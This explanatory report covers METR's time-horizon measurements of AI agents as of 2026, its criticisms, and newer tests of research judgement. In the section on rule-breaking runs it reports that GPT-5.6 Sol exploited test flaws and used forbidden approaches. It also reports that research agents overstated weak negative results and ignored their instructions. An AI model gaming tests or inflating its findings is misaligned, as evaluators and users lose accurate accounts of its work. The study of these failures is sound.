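So GPT-5 should have succeeded on about 27% of attempts at eight-hour tasks of this kind, which are three and a half times as long as its horizon. The same curve gives 66% for a one-hour task and 98% for a one-minute task. An agent may therefore complete some day-long projects and still fail on about a third of its attempts at one-hour tasks.

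The curve also implies much shorter horizons at higher success rates. At 99%, the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 26 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 26-second figure is therefore an extrapolation and may be well off. But an employer who wanted to leave an agent unsupervised would care much more about a high-reliability horizon like this than about the 50% horizon.

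### What the horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert. People often misread it as how long an agent can run before it breaks down. Agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete, so a successful run on a two-hour task may take well under an hour. An agent can also run all night on a task far beyond its horizon and produce nothing useful. METR (2026), a list of limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour.

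"Serial" matters because an agent can't reach a longer time horizon by doing more short tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% in a 50% time horizon is an average over tasks of that length, and an agent's success rate can differ widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would mostly help with the mixed third. A user who knows which kind of task the agent always gets right can rely on it for those instead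 of planning around the 50% average.

METR's human times come from experts who are good programmers but have never seen the code before and know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who has worked on the same code for years would be much faster. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, which suggests that a two-hour task for a contractor would take a maintainer between seven and 24 minutes. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times.

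This limits how well the horizon measures whether an agent could be a drop-in remote worker. Such a worker starts with a new hire's knowledge, so METR's contractors are a fair comparison for the first day. But after a few months, a human employee would be several times as fast at the same work, and the suite doesn't test whether an agent could improve that much too.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with an eight-hour horizon on this suite won't necessarily have one in accounting. The horizon may not apply to all software work either, because the suite consists of verifiable tasks and agents do worse on messier ones.

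### How fast horizons have grown

To measure the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line's slope is *b* per day, the doubling time is (log 2)/*b* days. In March 2025, the first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

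The current version of the paper adds OpenAI's o3, which has a horizon of about 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, so the horizon grew by a factor of about 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years.

METR is more confident in this slope than in any single horizon estimate. If the two-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, they raise the horizons of all models that can attempt them, which shifts the trend line up without making it much steeper. Such an error could make every estimate twice as high as it should be and still leave the doubling time about right.

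In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and revised 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people successfully on only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
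|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 197 days rely on their original readings.

Some of the faster growth comes from the change in tasks. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But growth had also sped up on the original suite, where the doubling time for models since 2024 was just over half the figure for the whole period, so the speed-up looks real. The 89-day figure is less certain than the others because it is based on the fewest models and the shortest period.

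### The readings up to 2026

The retesting shows how much a model's measured horizon can change even when the model stays the same. The table's figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 are the ones METR published in January 2026, before it corrected the fitting mistake.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
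| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes – 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes – 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes – 12 hours 9 minutes |
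| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not published | 11 hours 59 minutes | Not given here |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | Not published | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

GPT-5's horizon in the worked example was two hours and 17 minutes. Replacing it with three hours and 34 minutes, while keeping *β* the same, raises the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task from 27% to 34%.

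The estimate in the last row is at the limit of what the method can measure. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. For GPT-5, there were dozens of shorter tasks and a fair number of longer ones. For an agent with an estimated horizon near 16 hours, only a handful of tasks are longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. The upper end of the curve then depends on a few results and on the curve's assumed shape, so METR can't rule out a horizon of 55 hours.

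METR anticipated this limit in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which considered a hypothetical composite agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done. Although choosing the best result for each task favors lucky successes, the composite's horizon was only about ten hours on the original suite, or 15.5 hours after METR removed seven faulty tasks. Within a few months, a single real model had reached twelve hours on the enlarged suite.

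When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than before, and the result depended heavily on how it scored the runs with cheating (METR, 2026). Counting them as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The same choice had changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by little more than an hour. When a model's horizon is near the top of the suite's range, turning a few failures into passes leaves almost no failures to limit the estimate from the fitted curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes further evaluations of public models that METR has published since.

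## How far can time-horizon figures be trusted?

METR's time-horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about five to 66 hours. METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Critics, some of them at METR, have questioned the fitted curve, the human times, the scoring of suspicious runs and the tasks themselves, in addition to the noise. If one of these problems made every horizon too long by the same factor, the estimated growth rate would not change. But if the overestimate grew with task length, progress would also look faster than it is.

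### Too few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because few tasks in the suite are too hard for it. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which was then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

Most of the human times for the longest tasks are also estimated rather than measured. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite, but only five have measured times, compared with six before (METR, 2026). The extra tasks still helped narrow the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

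The same complaint came up when models were weaker. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems and raise its score, perhaps without meaning to.

Running the agents more often doesn't solve this, because an agent's repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A thousand runs on 228 tasks therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent runs would.

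The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. About half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks fail. At that rate, timing three successful attempts at a single task would take about six attempts and $48,000. METR would also have to find good programmers who can take a month off work. A reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that even the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect.

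METR nevertheless extended the suite in November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update's title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment and colleagues).

### The choice of curve

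In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which slightly exaggerated growth. But even the largest correction, 20%, is only about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimates for models since 2023.

After METR found one mistake, it looked for other choices that might matter. It refitted the results with about ten different curves and concentrated on Opus 4.6, whose estimate was the most sensitive to assumptions because it was the strongest model at the time.

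The logistic curve handles easy tasks poorly. It predicts almost certain success on very short ones, but agents occasionally fail them. Those failures would be extremely unlikely under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours that could offset this. As a result, a strictly better model can get a shorter horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

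Errors in the human times also affect time-horizon figures. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its guessed lengths within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many where the people were unusually slow or the guess was too high. An agent that solves one of these overestimated tasks gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

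To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% in the best models' horizons.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (METR's standard method) | 11 hours 59 minutes |
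| Perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The "private tasks" are those whose text and solutions METR has not published. Excluding the public tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because the model did so well on the public RE-Bench environments. That could mean the model was trained on those tasks. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally very good at this sort of optimisation problem, so METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

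All of these figures fall within the interval METR had already published, though the last only barely does. METR concludes that task selection is a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But the adjustments in the table all lower the estimate, which suggests that 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. One correction, ErnestScribbler's allowance for failed human attempts, lengthens horizons instead.

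### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian and Nguyen tested this assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept most of the method but replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which can rise quickly in one range and slowly in another. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability *p* that a model completes a task of length *t* follows

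log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log *t*)

Here *α* is the model's ability, *β* is a steepness that all models share, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR in effect assumes that *f* is a straight line. Fithian and Nguyen estimate its shape from the data, assuming only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. METR's chart shows a rise from three minutes to 30 as the same size as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. According to the spline, the first is much easier. So a model whose horizon rises from four minutes to 15 has gained almost two doublings but may hardly have improved.

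So a doubling is not a fixed amount of progress, at least in this part of the chart. Part of the reason may be that a task's length includes time that doesn't make it any harder for an agent. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that its human testers spent between 25% and 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Fithian and Nguyen also fitted each version on some families of tasks and tested it on others, and the spline predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the gain comes from models, mainly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two curves are almost the same.

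Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because it doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR's own alternative curves mostly give longer 80% horizons than the published ones, in some cases up to twice as long. The more elaborate of Fithian and Nguyen's versions does let difficulty vary in the way Moss wants, and its predictions for the strongest models are still very close to those of the simple curve. A tenfold error therefore seems unlikely, but an employer shouldn't rely heavily on an 80% horizon when respectable methods correct it in opposite directions.

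Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential growth. They rescaled the ability *α* to fit METR's chart, and the plotted values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's straight line seems to measure relative ability well even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

That reassurance only extends to tasks people have tested. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from a week to a month, but if they are much harder, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

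Outside METR's suite, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to whether AI will succeed at it. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on questions about videos. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, points out that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid software jobs. Kwa does not know why there was no correlation, given that expensive jobs should generally take longer.

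### Runs that break the rules

The two very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from two ways of scoring runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test or used a forbidden approach. METR also tried leaving those runs out.

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
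| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the runs as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

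METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, citing other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a model's risks, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it can't also count as evidence that the trend has continued.

METR thinks the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Better instructions and tighter tests might therefore narrow the gap between the three figures. In the meantime, though, the suite has so few very long tasks that losing any of them would make the figures less reliable.

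### Tidy tasks and slow humans

Witkin makes the most sweeping attack in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks the benchmark is beyond repair because of problems with both the tasks and the people METR timed.

Witkin says the tasks are unlike real software work. A program can score all of them. None involves other agents, few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and nothing in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. METR had listed these differences itself and rated the tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result.

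The models in that comparison are now very old, and a success rate for half the suite depends on how long its tasks are, so it can't replace a time horizon. Kwa and colleagues also found a similar but noisier growth trend on the messier tasks. But Witkin is right that the headline number applies to tidy tasks. METR agrees, and adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

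Kwa also concedes that developers can train a model on anything a program can grade. A test-maker who doesn't want to overstate the models' abilities therefore has to build tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training material, which is hard. According to Kwa, horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, and adds that some work is only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

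Real research work may be even further away. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and Google.

Witkin's second criticism is that METR's human times are too long. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50–100 an hour, so slow workers earned more. It also paid bonuses for success, but only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. Witkin also cites the experiment in which METR's contractors were many times slower than the people who maintain its software.

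METR accepts that its task times are probably longer than someone who knows the project would need. It argues that this applies about equally to every task, so the growth rate is unaffected. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for longer tasks, since nobody can be much quicker at a ten-second task, but a specialist might finish a "ten-hour" task in one hour. If so, horizons have grown more slowly than the chart suggests.

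For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that specialists would be no faster than METR's people on the shortest tasks but ten times as fast on the longest. GPT-2's horizon would stay at two seconds, while o3's would fall from 110 minutes to 11. The growth between them would be 330-fold instead of 3,300-fold, and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 290. Progress would look slower, but it would still be exponential and fast. The same error would have a larger effect over a shorter period. Between GPT-4, with a horizon of four minutes, and Opus 4.6, with one of 12 hours, the doubling time would rise from under five months to more than eight.

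Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. With so few attempts per task, he expects the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler added this uncertainty, the horizons' intervals widened by only 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the reanalysis couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and the chart understates growth. The bias Witkin describes would have the opposite effect, and no one has the data to say which is larger.

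In the comments on Transformer, one reader wrote that the graph clearly contains some signal and asked critics for testable predictions. Witkin replied that the graph should not change anyone's mind, beyond showing that AI is getting better at software engineering. The reader has the stronger argument, because the published horizons range from two seconds to 12 hours, a factor of more than 20,000, and none of the errors Witkin describes is nearly large enough to produce that range.

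### Ordering, growth rate and level

Time horizons are fairly reliable for ranking models that are far apart. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it listed old and new horizons for seven of the models it had retested. Some changed by more than half, but the order of the seven stayed the same. The old and new suites share many tasks, so this is an easier test than it sounds. Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Among the top models, even large differences are unreliable. The intervals for Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from their time horizons which of the three is the most capable.

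Long-run growth is the most secure result, and the one Kwa most wants to defend. The mix of tasks affects the estimated growth rate more than errors in measuring how long people take do, since switching to the new suite alone shortened the doubling time for the period since 2023 by about a fifth. But even with the tenfold error imagined above, horizons would have doubled at least every ten months or so.

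The recent acceleration is less certain because the corrections affect the newest models most. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had a published horizon of 12 hours six months later. That implies a doubling roughly every three and a half months, or every five and a half with the correction for errors in human times. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12 hours literally but still thinks it shows that forecasts made in January, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, were much too conservative.

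The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Moss finds that four growth curves fit the data equally well. The 95% interval for when time horizons reach 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, but July 2028 to March 2032 under one form of accelerating growth.

The absolute length of a time horizon is the least reliable part of the figures. ErnestScribbler estimates that if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical workers, by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. That would shift dates read off the trend by only five to eight months, but for someone deciding what to delegate today, it is the difference between a morning's work and more than a full day's. When Claude Opus 4.5's published horizon was four hours and 49 minutes, Kwa wrote that the true figure might as easily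 be three and a half hours or six and a half.

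## How do agents do on research work that is hard to check?

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can score. An automated AI researcher would also have to do work that no program can score, such as deciding whether an idea is worth a month of experiments. Tests of such work are newer and smaller, and most need experts to grade the results. In these tests, agents have generally done the engineering well but shown poor research judgement.

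### Longer tasks, mostly untimed

Kinniment and colleagues obtained only three formal baselines for the longer, more open-ended suite of November 2026. They paid $200 to $350 an hour, so one attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $14,000.

Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. If the estimates for all the long tasks were four times too high, roughly the margin of error METR gave for its earlier estimates, the strongest models' time horizons would be about two doublings too long.

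Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The 95% interval is 2.1 to 4.9 months, which corresponds to growth of about 50-fold to 5.5-fold a year. The previous suite's doubling times for models released since 2023 and since 2024 both fall inside this interval, so the update supports the fast growth of recent years but doesn't show whether growth is still speeding up. According to The Information, which Faisal cites, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

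The time a task takes people only partly predicts how hard it is for models. Among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the more expensive ones. The higher price may reflect scarcer expertise, which would mean that an hour of a rare specialist's work is harder for AI than an hour of work any good programmer could do. The exponential growth applies mainly to verifiable tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models had worse judgement than experts when feedback was slow or unclear.

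### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR tested models' judgement partly by asking them to design new AI evaluations, which is work METR does itself. Its researchers scored the designs on whether METR could use them. A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing, resist cheating, separate strong models from weak ones and be affordable. A program can't check a proposal for those qualities, and even its designer may not know for months whether it has them.

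METR describes some of the AI-designed evaluations as borderline useful, so Newsroom America's report that METR's staff considered none of them useful is slightly too harsh. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The best designs have improved a good deal in that year, but no model has produced an evaluation that METR clearly wants to use.

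In another METR test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for AI research because researchers often have to weigh arguments that no experiment will settle soon, for example about whether a safety method would still work on a much stronger model. An earlier METR evaluation also found Claude Mythos 5.1 below expert level at judging conceptual arguments.

Both tests are hard to interpret precisely. A model that doesn't know what METR's researchers know about which evaluations they have and which they need would look worse than its design skills deserve. For philosophical arguments, it is hard to find a correct answer to compare with. If the standard is what other people think of an argument, a model loses marks for disagreeing with them even when it is right. The update also includes few judgement tasks, so it is difficult to predict how quickly models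 will improve at them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgement-laden tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### When maintainers read the code

Even in software, where automatic tests are most common, passing them can be a much lower standard than satisfying an expert. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source projects. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code, and it succeeds if its repaired code passes a set of tests. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a forthcoming study of how success on these tasks translates into real-world effectiveness.

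METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review repairs that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half.

Tests check how a program behaves in the cases someone thought to test. Maintainers also care whether the next person can understand the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it could break something elsewhere. A rejected repair may still be useful, since programmers routinely revise their work after review. But someone has to do that review, and the benchmark score doesn't account for the time it takes.

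A stricter standard can drastically shorten a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the work that passed automatic tests at every task length, an agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, however short the task. The agent would have no 50% horizon, although half of its passing work would still be good enough to use. In practice, maintainers presumably object less often to tiny changes, so the horizon would shrink instead of disappearing. Still, a horizon measured with automatic tests is a poor guide to how much work an agent can hand over without a review.

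### Six days on an open research question

A maintainer's review still starts from a fault that someone has already described. To test agents on a whole research project, Kirgis and colleagues developed what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

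They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to Anthropic's models, separate GPU credits, its own computer and full web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference.

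| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Originality was the agents' highest score on the personas paper, and a lack of ideas does not seem to have been the main problem. Both agents understood the questions and proposed directions very close to those the human authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, got negative results, and presented them as substantial findings. An experienced researcher would have known that a negative result from a tiny dataset may only mean the dataset was too small to show an effect, and would have looked for better data.

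Both agents also dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, about 7% of the time available, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of the $3,000, even though they could see their spending and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left.

The agents had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. These reviewers never accepted a paper in dozens of rounds. The agents typically responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, when they should have run a better experiment.

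Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the scaffold had caused the failures. The original runs used OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. The team repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold, with the same time and API budget. Nearly all of the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and have released reviews and other materials so that other experts can judge for themselves, although they are withholding the paper and detailed logs from the project that is still private. Bias is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from reviewers who could point to specific faults in the experiments, though it might explain a borderline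 rejection.

Another way to evaluate this work is to submit AI-written papers to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, produced three manuscripts for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The main ACL conference accepted a paper by a system called Zochi that same year, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

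But acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. NeurIPS has twice had separate committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun of the process. Papers are also cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and publicise only the successes. A detailed review by two experts is therefore better evidence about an agent's research than one acceptance from an unknown number of submissions.

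The results date from August 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Joining a project halfway through

Researchers often ask an agent to fix a script or add a table in the middle of a project with many old files and earlier decisions. They rarely ask it to write a whole paper. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *ARE-bench* from these smaller requests. They recruited researchers who had used agents in their own projects, and collected the session records and project files.

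Each of the 75 tasks starts from a request that a researcher really made. The builders restore the project's files to their state at that moment, including abandoned drafts and failed attempts, and summarise the earlier requests that still apply. An average task has about ten such requests and 41 files. The agent carries out the request, and a judge marks its work against a hidden checklist.

Writing a fair checklist is the difficult part. The researcher was often unhappy with the original agent's work, so it can't serve as the model answer. Lin and colleagues work out what the researcher wanted, partly from complaints later in the session. They keep a requirement only if a competent researcher could have inferred it at the time, and they leave out personal preferences. Any method that meets the requirements can pass. To check the marking, they submit an empty answer, which should score close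 to zero, and a fabricated one that looks complete, which should score clearly below real attempts.

In one task, agents must repair the training program of a model called CylindFormer. Two attempts got the training running again. One passed all 20 items on the checklist, while the other passed 16 because it had changed parts of the method that the project's reference paper required. A researcher who only checked that the program ran would have accepted both, and might have spent weeks training the wrong model.

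An agent completes a task only if it passes every item. Averaged over three rounds, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 66.2% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 56.9%. The other five models each completed about 40% or less, and the lowest-scoring, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 25.8%.

This scoring is severe because the checklists average about 16 items. If errors were independent, an agent that got 97% of items right would complete 61% of such tasks, and one that got 92% right would complete only 26%. The seven models' scores spanned 13 percentage points on single items, compared with 40 on whole tasks. For a researcher, though, the stricter score is often the relevant one, because a table with one column from an outdated experiment is wrong even if the other columns are right.

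Lin and colleagues also graded the same work with a shorter checklist, which covered the required deliverables and general good practice but left out requirements from the project's history and files. Three models each completed about 69% of tasks by the shorter checklist. With the full checklist, the rates fell to 40.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 31.6% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 28.4% for Kimi-K3.

Some of that fall is inevitable, because adding items to an all-or-nothing checklist can lower the score but never raise it. The widening gap between models is more telling. DeepSeek's model and Kimi-K3 were within half a point on the short checklist but more than 11 points apart on the full one. They would have scored about the same on a benchmark that gives each agent a clean start, although one is considerably better at respecting decisions someone has already made.

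ARE-bench doesn't test whether an agent can choose a good research question, since a person has already decided what to do next. Lin and colleagues also selected only tasks of medium or high difficulty whose outcome they could check from the record. ARE-bench is still a closer test of OpenAI's "research intern" than the shadow evaluations, which tested for something more like an independent researcher. For every model, designing and running experiments were among the three hardest of the seven stages of research.

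### Why training might produce this gap

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics and gives AI its advantage on verifiable tasks. It requires many attempts with reliable scores. If an agent takes ten minutes to attempt a coding problem, one computer can produce about a thousand scored attempts in a week. A research direction that takes six months to evaluate gives two scores a year, and a good result may be due as much to luck as to the choice of direction.

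A developer could pay experts to judge the attempts sooner. At the rates METR paid for its new baselines, grading a thousand attempts for an hour each would cost $200,000 to $350,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. Experts also disagree, which is a more serious obstacle than the cost. In the NeurIPS experiments, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. A model trained on such scores would learn partly from noise, and might also learn to write papers that appeal to reviewers without being more accurate.

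The pattern of recent progress provides some evidence for this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models work on without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may have concentrated their reinforcement learning on other kinds of work. But it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could easily have missed a change.

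Training on checkable tasks can't explain every failure in the shadow evaluations. The agents exceeded a strict limit on the paper's length, even though a page count is easy to check. They also ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for a review. The agents seem to have lost track of their instructions over several days, a problem that better memory or a better scaffold might fix without any improvement in judgement.

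The AI reviewers further complicate the explanation. If a model can identify the faults in a weak paper, developers could use its reviews to train agents, and research papers would be partly checkable. But the reviewer would also need to recognise good work. If it rejects every draft, it is right about the bad ones, but an agent can't use its verdicts to tell which drafts are better.

### What would show the gap closing

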